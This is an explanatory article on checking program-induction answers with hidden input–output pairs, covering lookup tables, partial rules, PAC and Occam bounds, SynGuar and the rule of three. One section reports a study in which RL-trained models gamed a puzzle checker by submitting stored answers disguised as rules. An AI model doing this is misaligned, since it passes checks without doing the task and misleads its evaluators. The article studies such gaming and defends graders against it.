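# Held-out input–output pairs as a check on program induction answers

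## Induction from examples, hardcoded answers and hidden pairs

Program induction is the task of recovering a program from examples of what it does. Someone supplies a few inputs, each with its desired output, and a solver (a search algorithm or, in recent work, usually a language model) writes a program meant to give the right outputs for other inputs too. The task is also called programming by example or inductive program synthesis. Its best-known product is FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text transformation from a few completed cells. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, describe a typical user as someone who knows how a column of names should look but cannot write the regular expression (a text-matching pattern) needed to reformat it.

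As Chan and Cotterell note, infinitely many programs fit any finite set of input–output pairs but differ on other inputs. Many of these programs are useless. The crudest one stores the answers from the examples and returns something arbitrary for every other input, yet it fits the examples perfectly. Graders therefore withhold some pairs and test the solver's program on them.

The reference program is the program that produced the input–output pairs, and it defines the right output for every input. The solver sees the visible pairs. The grader withholds the hidden pairs, also called held-out pairs, and uses them to grade the solver's answer.

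Some papers use "program induction" differently. In *RobustFill* (2017), it means that a neural network reads the examples and a new input and generates the new output directly, without writing a program. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) uses nearly the opposite terminology, calling that method transductive and reserving "inductive" for methods that produce an explicit program. The difference matters for grading because a grader can test a written program on as many further inputs as time allows, but can check a directly generated output only against the one input it was generated for.

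### A leap-year task and three programs that fit it

In one example, the reference program takes a year from 2001 to 2400 and returns true if it is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar and false otherwise. The solver receives four pairs: 2019 false, 2020 true, 2021 false, 2024 true. The three short Python programs below fit all four.

```python
def table(year):
    return year in (2020, 2024)

def by_four(year):
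    return year % 4 == 0

def gregorian(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

`table` is a lookup-table program that stores the visible answers and returns a default, here false, for any other input. Solvers often write the same thing as a chain of if-else branches, one per example. The years 2001 to 2400 include 97 leap years and the table holds two of them, so it wrongly returns false for the other 95.

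`by_four` is a partial rule, meaning that it computes its answer from the input but errs on one class of inputs. It is wrong on 2100, 2200 and 2300, which are divisible by 4 but are not leap years, and right on the remaining 397 inputs. `gregorian` also excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400, and it matches the reference program on every input. The four visible pairs don't distinguish the two programs, because none of them contains a century year.

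### Stored answers and partial rules in practice

Solvers do write both lookup tables and partial rules. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, illustrate the first with eight visible pairs for prime factorisation, such as 12 giving [2, 2, 3]. A model with no description of the task can write one branch per pair, which they call "a lookup table, not an algorithm", and the result fails on 9. In their own system, a language model rewrites candidate programs over many rounds. The prompt discourages matching exact inputs, and the score includes a penalty for memorisation. Even so, 42 runs failed the hidden pairs, and 36 of those had a perfect score on the visible ones. The failed programs averaged 834 characters, against 250 for the successful ones. Dong and colleagues associate steadily growing programs with patchwork, in which the model keeps adding logic to fit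 the examples. Such programs fall somewhere between a table and a partial rule, with no sharp line between the two.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports purer cases of stored answers. In its puzzles, a model is given descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a logical rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that tests answers only on the given trains will also accept a list of which trains go east. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, sometimes submitted such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, never did. For GPT-5-mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers wrote the list in the syntax of a rule by naming particular cars, so it looked like a real hypothesis.

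Helff and colleagues caught these answers by renaming the trains and checking again rather than by using hidden pairs, but the answers exploited the same weakness, a check limited to what the solver has seen. They also trained two copies of one base model, changing only the checker that gave the reward. The copy rewarded for fitting the given labels began taking shortcuts, while the copy whose answers had to remain correct after the renaming did not. These results come from one benchmark of logic puzzles, so they establish that trained models will submit stored answers but give little indication of how often they would do so in Python.

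*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of ordinary Python functions in which the solver starts with ten visible pairs from a hidden function. The first program that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote fitted all ten pairs in 67.6% of cases. The share fell to 38.9% when the program also had to survive an automated search for inputs on which it and the reference differ. So 640 of the 1,506 programs that fitted the visible pairs, more than two in five, were wrong, though the count does not separate lookup tables from partial rules.

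One example from Wei and colleagues is an odd case of a partial rule. The hidden function checks whether elements are unique. A model wrote a version that compares them two at a time, and it passed every visible pair. The reference program raises a type error when Python cannot put the elements into a set, but the model's version does not. The model's version is therefore wrong, though many programmers would consider it better, because the reference program defines the correct output even when that output is a crash.

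### Grading step by step

Before the solver sees anything, whoever sets the task picks some inputs, runs the reference program on each and records the outputs. The grader then shows the solver some of these input–output pairs and hides the rest. In the leap-year task, for example, the grader might show the pairs for 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2024 and hide those for 2023, 2028 and 2100.

The split between shown and hidden pairs varies. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, show five pairs and hide one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, show the first half of the pairs with a short message about the program. They say that hiding the other half discourages overfitting through if-else logic.

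The solver returns source code, and the grader runs it on each hidden input and compares the result with the recorded output. A submitted program may crash or run forever, so the grader also needs a rule for those cases. Chan and Cotterell run every program under a time limit and treat a crash or timeout as a special error value, which counts as an output. The results for the three leap-year programs are as follows.

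| Hidden input | Reference output | `table` | `by_four` | `gregorian` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | false | false | false | false |
| 2028 | true | **false** | true | true |
| 2100 | false | false | **true** | false |

All three candidates pass the pair for 2023, so running it does not help the grader. The table fails the pair for 2028, a leap year it does not contain, but `by_four` passes. Catching `by_four` takes a century year such as 2100. The table gets 2100 right only because its default happens to be correct there, so a grader who had hidden only 2100 would have rejected a program with three errors and accepted one with 95. An input on which two programs return different outputs is a distinguishing input for those two programs, and hidden inputs differ greatly in which programs they distinguish.

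A program usually has to pass every hidden pair to count as correct. Dong and colleagues apply this rule when they decide whether a task is solved, and they use the fraction of pairs passed only to follow a search in progress. The example shows one reason for the strict rule, since `table` and `by_four` each get two of the three hidden pairs right and a fractional score would rate them equal.

Even under the strict rule, a wrong program can give the right output on every hidden pair. This is a false pass. For example, a program that returns true when the year is divisible by 4 and not by 100 fits the four visible pairs and passes all three hidden ones, but it is wrong on 2400.

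The grader compares outputs, not source text, because the same function can be written in many ways. Bunel and colleagues measured how much this matters in Karel, a teaching language in which a small agent moves about a grid. Their best model, trained with a reward for correct behaviour, produced programs that were right on all six pairs in 77.12% of tasks but matched the reference program's text in only 32.17%. A model trained to reproduce the reference text matched it more often (39.94%) but was right on all six pairs less often (71.91%). Comparing source text would have rejected more than half of the best model's programs that were right on all six pairs. With only one hidden pair per task, some of those programs may still be wrong on other inputs.

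They call this program aliasing, and their own illustration shows that the term covers two situations. One program repeats "put a marker, move, turn left" four times, and the other repeats the same three actions for as long as the agent's cell has no marker. On the pair they show, both programs end with the same grid. But if the agent starts on a cell that already holds a marker, the second program stops at once, while the first still runs all four repetitions. The programs therefore compute different functions, even though they agree on this example. Comparing outputs will reveal the difference only if another pair starts the agent on a marked cell.

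### Equality, error rate and the ability of the solver

A reader might conclude from a pass on hidden pairs that the program equals the reference, that it is right on most inputs, or that the solver is good at program induction. One of these can be true while another is false. Each has a counterpart in *CodeARC*, which states the goal as equality with the reference on every input, tests each program on a finite set of inputs, and reports the results as a success rate for the model.

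Equality, meaning agreement with the reference program on every input, is the strictest criterion. On the leap-year task, a grader can check it by running the submitted program on all 400 years. When the input space is unbounded (all integers, say, or all strings), a single mismatch disproves equality, but testing cannot establish it, because for any finite set of tested inputs some program agrees with the reference on all of them and differs on an input outside the set. Reading the code does not solve this in general either. Chan and Cotterell cite Rice's 1953 result, from which it follows that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on every input, and Wei and colleagues conclude that no perfect grader exists. A mathematician can still prove that two particular versions of the leap-year rule are equivalent.

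A weaker demand is that the program be right on most of the inputs that matter. To state it, the grader has to name a distribution of inputs, μ. If f is the submitted program and r the reference, the error rate is

e = Pr[f(x) ≠ r(x)], with x drawn from μ.

With all 400 years equally likely, e is 23.75% for `table` and 0.75% for `by_four`. If the years run only from 2001 to 2099, `by_four` is never wrong and `table` is wrong about 22% of the time. But on the century years 2100, 2200, 2300 and 2400, `by_four` is wrong 75% of the time and `table` 25%. An error rate therefore means very little unless the distribution is stated, and the choice of distribution is not always obvious. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), the distribution depends on the program, so that the inputs are relevant to its logic. Hidden pairs drawn at random from μ are evidence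 about e, and more of them are needed to find an error when e is smaller.

Equality or a low error rate on a single task is weak evidence of the solver's ability, because a weak solver can get one task right by luck and a strong one can miss a task whose visible pairs were uninformative. Measuring ability at program induction takes many tasks, and the tasks need a distribution just as the inputs do. The same 2026 paper draws its training programs from one distribution and allows the test programs to come from another.

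Prior knowledge complicates the inference further. Macfarlane and Bonnet take up an argument by François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark, that built-in knowledge or masses of training data can produce high scores on a test of skill and hide how well a system adapts to something new. One would want to measure how efficiently the system acquires a skill from little experience, and the leap-year task does this badly. A solver that answers with the full Gregorian rule has written a correct program, but it cannot have learned the exception for century years from four pairs that include no century year, so it must have known the rule already.

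Wei and colleagues measured one such effect by running their benchmark twice on the same pairs and hidden functions, once with informative function names such as `is_palindrome` and once with a neutral name for every function. The success rate of o3-mini was 59.5% with the informative names and 52.7% without them. Neutral names remove only that clue, and the functions come from published coding benchmarks, so some of them may well have been in a model's training data.

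## What the visible pairs alone can establish

A solver can discard every program that gets a visible pair wrong. The remaining programs form the version space. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, built a learning method that keeps a representation of every rule that fits the data and removes the rules that conflict with each new example. The method never has to backtrack, because it never commits to a single rule that a later example might refute. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. His later report, *An analysis of generalization as search problem* (1979), treats learning from examples as a search through possible descriptions and compares programs by their search strategies.

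In the leap-year task, the four visible pairs carry no information about the other 396 years unless the solver rules out some functions in advance or prefers some to others. There are 2^400 ways to assign true or false to the 400 years. Each pair fixes the value for one year and so halves the number of possible functions. After four pairs, 2^396 remain, including the functions that `table`, `by_four` and `gregorian` compute. For any year not yet shown, the remaining functions are split evenly between true and false.

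### How synthesizers store a huge version space

Synthesizers like FlashFill rule out most functions by allowing only programs in a small special-purpose language. *SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) uses a language whose programs join constant strings and substrings of the input. A program locates the start and end of each substring by a fixed position or a regular expression match. Even in this language, about 10^42 programs can be consistent with a single pair.

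PROSE, the framework they used to build one of their synthesizers, stores such a set as a graph called a version-space algebra. It builds the graph by working backwards from the output. Each operator of the language has a witness function, which takes an output and returns the arguments that could have produced it. For joining strings, these are the ways of cutting the output in two, and each piece then becomes a smaller problem of the same kind. A leaf of the graph holds an explicit list of programs, a union node represents all the programs from its children, and a join node represents an operator applied to every combination of programs from its children.

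Join nodes keep the graph compact. Suppose an output consists of four words and three commas, and the language has 1,000 expressions that produce each of the seven parts. The graph stores 7,000 expressions but represents 1,000^7, or 10^21, programs. Counting them takes one pass from the leaves upwards, adding at union nodes and multiplying at join nodes. This method suits string operations with simple inverses, but Python's loops and changing variables are harder to decompose.

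### Why Python never leaves a single candidate

Infinitely many Python programs fit any finite set of input–output pairs, so the visible pairs alone can never narrow the candidates to one program. Adding a branch that changes a fitting program's output on a single input outside the pairs produces another fitting program that computes a different function.

The search can remain hard even with a narrower grammar. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete*, studied a minimal language with loops, in which a grammar specifies the permitted programs. Deciding whether any permitted program fits a finite set of examples is as hard as the halting problem. A search can confirm that such a program exists by finding it, but no algorithm can always confirm that none exists. When the program has to meet its specification on all inputs, the problem moves two levels up the arithmetical hierarchy,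 which ranks problems by how many alternating "for all" and "there exists" conditions they involve. Kim calls the step from a finite set of inputs to an infinite one generalization, and remarks that the task has received almost no research.

Any solver that returns one Python program has therefore applied a preference among the programs that fit the visible pairs, even if nobody stated it. The preference stated most often is for short programs. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes Python programs that explain an agent's observed behaviour, with instructions to keep them concise and fast. The paper justifies this with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives shorter programs a higher prior probability and limits the total expected prediction error by the length of the shortest program that generates the data. That limit applies to predictions averaged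 over all programs, an average no computer can calculate, so it is a reason for the instruction but doesn't guarantee anything about the program the model writes.

### The PAC bound for a finite set of programs

For a finite set of programs, a short calculation gives a number of visible pairs that suffices. The result goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), a paper by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. It belongs to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant had founded three years earlier. The bound uses four quantities:

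- H is the set of programs the solver may return, chosen before anyone draws the pairs, and |H| is the number of programs in it.
- e is the largest error rate the grader will accept, measured on the distribution μ from which the inputs come.
- δ is the accepted probability that an unlucky draw of pairs makes the guarantee fail.
- m is the number of visible pairs, with inputs drawn independently from μ.

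Take a program in H whose error rate is greater than e. On one random input it agrees with the reference program with probability less than 1 − e. Because the inputs are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the program agrees on all m inputs with probability less than (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). H contains at most |H| such bad programs. The probability that at least one of them fits every pair is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is below |H| · exp(−em). This is at most δ whenever

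m > (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / e.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every program in H that fits the m pairs then has an error rate of at most e, so the bound holds whichever of them the solver returns. The probability refers to the draw of the pairs, not to any particular program.

The size of H enters only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of programs doubles that term. Halving e doubles m. Suppose a solver for the leap-year task chooses among 1,000 rules and the grader wants to exclude, with δ = 0.02, every rule as bad as `by_four`, which errs on 0.75% of years. The formula gives 1,443 random draws. There are only 400 years, so checking each one once would take fewer checks and show with certainty whether a rule is correct.

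The multiplication is valid only if the pairs are drawn independently. Someone who thinks up a few typical years will probably never think of 2100, and a hundred such examples can all miss the same class of inputs. Showing the same pair a hundred times increases m but provides no more evidence than showing it once. The bound does not apply to the four leap-year pairs because nobody drew them at random.

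An infinite H can still be learnable. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build" in men, where the true rule is a range of weights combined with a range of heights. Each such rule is a rectangle in weight and height, and there are infinitely many of them, but a learner that returns the smallest rectangle containing all the positive examples needs at most (4/e) ln(4/δ) examples. At e = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, that is 424 examples.

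Whether any fixed number of visible pairs is enough depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes/no answers. For these rectangles it is 4, and for a finite class it is at most log₂|H|. Blumer and colleagues prove that one sample size can work for every target and every distribution only if the VC dimension is finite. For Python it is infinite, because lookup-table programs can produce any pattern of answers on any finite set of inputs. So no fixed number of visible pairs is enough for Python as a whole.

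### Charging each program for its length

The way round this is to give different programs different guarantees. Write every program in a code in which no program's text is the beginning of another's, and let b be the length of a program in bits. In place of an equal share of the failure probability δ, give each program a share of δ · 2^(−b). For a code of this kind the shares add up to at most δ, even over infinitely many programs. The same calculation as before then shows that a program of b bits that fits all the pairs has an error rate of at most e once

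m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / e.

A table of m yes/no answers takes about m bits, and more if it also has to store the inputs. Setting b = m in the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of ln 2, about 69%, plus a small term, which is higher than the 50% error rate of guessing by coin toss. More pairs do not help, because the table grows with them, but the limit for a rule of fixed length falls as m rises. The return expression of `gregorian` has 54 characters, or 378 bits at seven bits per character. If the years come from a range much longer than 400 years, the limits at δ = 0.02 are as follows.

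| Visible pairs (m) | Limit on error rate, `gregorian` (378 bits) | Limit on error rate, table of m answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none (above 100%) | 73% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 70% |
| 5,300 | 5% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 69% |

The one exception is when nearly all the answers are the same, because a table of the rare ones then compresses well and can get a respectable limit. But a program that always returned the common answer would also be right nearly all the time.

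For programs of realistic length, the formula requires a great many pairs. At seven bits per character and an error rate of 5%, it requires about 81,000 pairs for the average failed program in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, which has 834 characters, and about 24,000 for the average successful one, which has 250. No solver in such experiments sees nearly that many. The bound is so cautious because it covers every program of a given length, including the vast majority that no solver would ever write.

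A learner is an Occam algorithm if the programs it returns grow more slowly than the sample they explain. Blumer and colleagues describe this as a link between learning and data compression. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, strengthens a partial converse of their theorem. The result is that any PAC learnable class can be learned by an Occam algorithm if adding a finite list of exceptions to any member gives another member, as it does for Python programs.

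None of this proves that short programs are more likely to be true. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) justifies preferring a simpler class of hypotheses only as a means to better guarantees. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) goes further and attributes the bound to the small number of short programs, not to their simplicity. This is mathematically correct. If someone picked a thousand very long programs at random before seeing any data, and one of them fitted every pair, it would have the same guarantee as a short program that did so from a class of a thousand.

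### SynGuar

Most synthesizers stop after a handful of examples without calculating how many they need. Wang and colleagues built SynGuar to calculate, while the synthesizer is running, how many more examples it needs. They apply the bound to the programs still in the version space because the full language is infinite or too large for the bound to be useful.

SynGuar first draws random pairs, one or several at a time, and after each draw updates the version space and counts the surviving programs. Once the count is low enough, it puts that number into the formula as |H| and draws as many new pairs as the formula requires. It then returns any program that fits both batches, or nothing if no program does. The second batch has to be new because the derivation requires H to be chosen before the pairs are drawn, and the first batch was used to determine H.

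Their worked example is a tokenizing task, in which the program must find the first four words of a string and put commas between them. After two pairs, the synthesizer's program took the first two characters as the first word, because both inputs had two characters before the first separator. The program was still overfitting after nine pairs. The estimated number of surviving programs fell from about 10^42 after the first pair to 10^20 after the second, 10^12 after the third and 304,128 after the fourth. The fifth pair removed none, the sixth reduced the number to 864, and 18 remained after the twelfth.

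For 18 programs, e = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives

(ln 18 + ln 50) / 0.05 = (2.890 + 3.912) / 0.05 = 136.05,

so 137 further pairs suffice, and 149 in total. Had SynGuar applied the formula straight after the first pair, it would have needed 2,018 more. The stopping rule explains why it went no further than twelve. With the authors' default settings, the first phase winds up once fewer than 1/δ programs survive, here 50. By then ln(1/δ) is the larger term in the formula, and shrinking the version space further saves little. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the first phase draws pairs in small enough steps, this rule never uses more than twice as many pairs as the best possible rule of its kind.

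The SynGuar experiments used two synthesizers. One uses PROSE and ran on 16 data-wrangling tasks, such as changing a date format. The other builds programs without conditions and then joins them with if-then-else, an approach called synthesis through unification (STUN). It ran on 59 tasks from SyGuS, a program-synthesis competition. The settings were again e = 0.05 and δ = 0.02. A program counted as correct only if it was equivalent to the target, which is stricter than the theory's guarantee of at most 5% error.

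| | PROSE, 16 tasks | STUN, 59 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of pairs with SynGuar | 197 | 357 |
| Targets correct in every run, with SynGuar | 14 | 53 |
| Correct runs, with SynGuar | 481 of 512 | 159 of 177 |
| Targets correct in every run, four random pairs | 0 | 33 |
| Correct runs, four random pairs | 176 of 512 | 121 of 177 |

With only the examples that the SyGuS benchmark supplies, usually a few per task, the second synthesizer found 36 of the 59 targets without SynGuar. Wang and colleagues compare this figure and the 0 of 16 with SynGuar's 53 and 14. The zero overstates the failure, because a target counts only if all 32 runs succeed, and about a third of the individual runs did. The comparison is also between a few examples and a few hundred. It shows that a handful of pairs leaves these synthesizers prone to overfitting, but a synthesizer given a fixed 200 or 400 random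 pairs might have done as well as SynGuar, though SynGuar's counting provides a reason to stop at a particular number.

The results on conditions bear directly on lookup tables. The STUN synthesizer searches programs with no condition first, then those with one, then those with two. For one target that needed no condition, 213 pairs were enough to accept a program without any. Accepting a program with one condition would have taken about 1,300 pairs, and accepting one with two conditions about 2,400. Every if-branch that the language permits enlarges the set of programs that could fit by accident, and a Python solver can add any number of branches.

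### The conditions behind the guarantee

SynGuar works only if the programs in the search space can be counted. Wang and colleagues had to design their second synthesizer around this counting, and it gives upper limits rather than exact counts. An upper limit is safe because it can only lead to using more pairs than necessary. Unrestricted Python allows infinitely many programs, so it has no finite count to put into the formula.

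The pairs must also be drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the program will be used on. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* lists independent, identically distributed and noiseless samples among the assumptions of these results. In the PROSE experiments, the inputs were random strings of 8 to 16 characters with extra spaces. A program with an error rate under 5% on such strings could do worse on a column of real names. FlashFill users don't draw inputs at random either, since their examples are whichever cells they happened to fill in.

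Finally, the space has to contain the target. The inequality does not depend on this, because a bad program is unlikely to survive whether or not a good one exists. But if the space contains no good program, a solver given enough pairs will most likely have nothing to return. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that met this condition. Of 100 SyGuS tasks, they dropped 10 with yes/no outputs, which their language did not cover, and another 31 whose target they could not write by hand within the synthesizer's size limit. Their result of 53 out of 59 therefore covers only tasks whose targets were known to be in the space.

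### Language models as a source of preferences

Recent work replaces the count of programs with probabilities from a language model. Chan and Cotterell restate the bound for a prior p⁰, which gives each program f a probability p⁰(f). With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that agrees with the reference on N random inputs has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/p⁰(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

The description-length bound is the special case in which p⁰(f) is 2^(−b). A language model can assign plausible code a much higher probability than an encoding at seven bits per character does. If it gives a program a probability of one in a million, 355 pairs are enough to bound the program's error rate at 5% with δ = 0.02, regardless of the program's length.

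The bound remains valid even if the model's probabilities are poor, because they are used only to divide up δ. Choosing the most probable program, however, relies on the probabilities being right. Chan and Cotterell grouped sampled programs by their outputs and found that, for all six models they tested, the largest group contained the target far less often than its probability implied. They add that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones a person would find most plausible, and that the models might be better calibrated against functions that are.

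Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* how much a good preference among programs can reduce the number of examples needed. They gave models 100 labelled examples of a hidden yes/no rule, had them write up to five programs and used another 100 examples to pick the best. When GPT-5-Thinking wrote the programs with access to tools, the chosen program was right on all 10,000 test inputs in 10 of 13 tasks. One task was to find the parity of ten unknown positions in a string of 100 bits. For a compact Python program for such a rule, their version of the description-length bound guarantees 99.5% accuracy after 100,000 examples, which implies that a 95% guarantee would take roughly 10,000.

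There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and any two different choices give different answers on half of all inputs. With that number as |H|, e = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the bound gives 69 examples. A solver that has already settled on "parity of ten positions" can therefore identify the right positions from the examples it has. The examples do not supply the idea of considering parities, which comes from the model's training.

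In the same study, a small language model, BLOOM-75M, behaved like the lookup table. After training on 100,000 examples of the ten-position task, it reached 100% accuracy on those examples and 50.7% on new ones, which is chance. The bound does not rule this out, because it applies only to short programs that fit the data. A solver may also fail to find a short program that exists. A few lines of Python can compute a rule based on the SHA-256 hash function, but the best of all the methods reached 54% on it.

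*Compiling Deterministic Structure into SLM Harnesses* (2026) applies the bound to plans that combine Python scripts with calls to a language model. It makes the set of plans finite by assuming that the best plan has a limited length, and argues that the prior of the model writing the plans narrows the set searched. That narrower set is hard to measure, which matters because the bound is only as accurate as the value used for |H|.

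A guarantee based on a language model's probabilities also requires that those probabilities not depend on any of the N pairs counted. In Chan and Cotterell's method, the model reads a few initial pairs before it assigns probabilities, and the N inputs are a separate random sample. If someone prompts a model with every visible pair and then takes the probability of its answer, none of those pairs can count toward N. Pairs drawn after the program is finished do not have this problem, and the bound for them has no ln|H| term.

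## How many randomly drawn hidden pairs a program should pass

A grader who draws the hidden pairs at random can calculate how much a pass is worth, and the calculation is shorter than the one for visible pairs. The solver has handed in one program. Its error rate e on the distribution μ is unknown to the grader, and it gives the right output on one random input with probability 1 − e. If the grader draws h inputs independently from μ, the program passes all of them with probability

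(1 − e)^h,

which is at most exp(−eh). A program with an error rate of e or more therefore gets a false pass with probability at most δ whenever

h ≥ ln(1/δ) / e.

For example, 60 pairs are enough to catch a program that errs on 5% of inputs with 95% probability.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the error rate e of a program that has passed all h pairs. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so a program with an error rate above 3/h would have failed at least one pair with at least 95% probability. After h passes, the grader can therefore state with 95% confidence that e is below about 3/h, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/h.

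The rule is common in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on how frequent a side effect can be if no patient in a trial had it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, and its origin is unknown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For smaller samples, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/h), is noticeably lower than 3/h.

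The next table gives both limits and the chance that each of the two wrong leap-year programs passes that many hidden pairs when all 400 years are equally likely.

| Hidden pairs passed (h) | Exact limit on e, 95% confidence | Rule of three | Chance that `table` passes | Chance that `by_four` passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no limit | 76% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 26% | 96% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 7% | 93% |
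| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 1 in 12 million | 64% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | practically zero | 10% |

Passing five hidden pairs rules out only error rates above about 45% for a program. Passing one rules out almost nothing, and Bunel and colleagues used only one hidden pair per task in their Karel experiments. Over several thousand tasks, the share of programs that fail their single pair is still a good estimate of the solver's average error rate. But it doesn't show which of the passing programs are wrong. It also doesn't distinguish a solver whose programs all fail on a tenth of their inputs from one where a tenth of the programs fail on every input.

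In the leap-year task, `table` is wrong on 95 of the 400 years. It passes one random pair with probability 305/400 and five with probability 0.7625^5, about 26%. Eleven pairs catch it with probability just under 95%, so the grader needs twelve to reach that level. `by_four` is wrong on only 3 of the 400 years and needs 398 pairs. Because independent draws can repeat a year, those 398 cover only about 252 different years. A grader who never draws the same year twice needs only 253 pairs. Random drawing therefore catches this stored-answer program with few pairs but needs many to catch a rule with a rare exception.

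### Why the size of the program space drops out

The bound for visible pairs contains ln|H| because the solver picks a program that fits those pairs. Among a trillion wrong programs, some may fit by luck, and the solver may return one of them. The solver doesn't use the hidden pairs to choose, so the grader only has to consider the probability that the returned program passes them by luck, without summing probabilities over H.

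In Wang and colleagues' SynGuar example (e = 0.05, δ = 0.02), the synthesizer needed 137 more pairs because 18 programs were still possible. If it had first chosen one of them, 79 pairs would have been enough. The saving is modest because few programs remained.

For Python, at the same settings, the description-length bound requires about 81,000 visible pairs for the average failed program of Dong and colleagues, while the test bound requires 79 hidden pairs for a program of any length, including a lookup table. The statistical case for hiding pairs is that the grader needs far fewer of them and doesn't have to know which language the solver used, how it searched or how many programs it considered. Hidden pairs don't help the solver find a good program, though, so a solver that always writes lookup tables will keep failing.

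The derivation assumes that the solver fixes its program before the grader draws the hidden pairs. The grader can also draw them earlier if nothing about them reaches the solver. Dong and colleagues meet this condition because their search uses only the visible pairs and they run the final program on the hidden ones once. A grader who scores many candidates on the same hidden pairs and keeps the best one needs more pairs.

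### How many of the passing programs are wrong

The 95% is a probability over random draws of the hidden pairs. It does not mean that a passing program is 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how often the solver submits bad programs.

In the CodeARC results of Wei and colleagues, 640 of the 1,506 programs that fitted the visible pairs were wrong. If the other 866 were correct and each wrong program erred on 5% of random inputs (the real error rates are unknown and surely vary), about 383 wrong programs would pass ten random hidden pairs, making up 31% of all passing programs. With sixty pairs, about 29 would pass, making up 3%. Ten pairs might be enough for a solver that rarely makes mistakes.

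### Default answers and skewed outputs

The table program passes as many random pairs as it does because most years are not leap years. Its default answer, false, is correct for 303 of the 400 years. The two leap years it stores raise that only to 305, so random pairs barely distinguish it from a program that always returns false.

A default answer that is right with probability q passes all h random pairs with probability q^h. The number of pairs needed to reject it with 95% probability rises steeply as the outputs become more uneven.

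| Share of inputs on which the default is right (q) | Hidden pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 75.75% (always false, leap-year task) | 11 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |

When there are only two possible outputs, one of them is right at least half the time, so no yes/no task can do better than the second row. Tasks with long outputs usually can. In the prime-factorisation example of Dong and colleagues, the inputs run from 1 to 1,000. A lookup table of their eight visible pairs is right on those eight numbers, and its default output can be right on at most one more, since no two numbers have the same factorisation. This table fails a single random hidden pair more than 99% of the time.

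Long outputs give much less protection against partial rules. A program might divide out the factors 2, 3, 5 and 7 and then append whatever is left, as if that were always prime. It fits all eight visible pairs and first fails at 121, which is 11 × 11. It is wrong on 113 of the numbers up to 1,000, an error rate of 11.3%. Catching it with 95% probability takes 25 random pairs, about twice as many as for the leap-year table.

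A grader can correct for skew by drawing true and false cases equally often. In the leap-year task, this raises the error rate of `table` from 23.75% to 49%, and five pairs are then enough to catch it. But `by_four` errs only on years whose right answer is false, and the grader now draws each of those years less often, so the number of pairs needed to catch it rises from 398 to 604. Any limit on e also applies to the rebalanced distribution, in which leap years are twice as common as on the calendar.

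### Verdicts that changed when graders added tests

The formulas describe what a given number of passes guarantees. Researchers have studied how often graders accept wrong programs in practice, but mostly on tasks that come with a written description.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) re-examined HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Their tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs per task and then altered these automatically, for example by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. A reference program supplied the correct outputs. The average rose to 764.1 tests per task.

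GPT-4's success rate on 164 tasks fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of its 145 accepted programs, or about one in seven, were wrong. In another example, ChatGPT had to write a program that returned the sorted common elements of two lists. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but it passed every original test.

The extra tests also changed rankings. ChatGPT had tied with the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beaten another, Phind-CodeLlama, but it fell behind both on the larger test set. The smaller test set had therefore inflated some models' scores more than others', so subtracting a fixed percentage from every score would not have corrected them.

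Liu and colleagues then cut the test set to about 16 tests per task, roughly one in 47, and GPT-4 scored 78.0%. With this smaller set, 17 of the 20 reversals remained. The researchers had chosen these tests partly for catching wrong programs from other models, so the result does not conflict with the table of passes, which assumes random draws.

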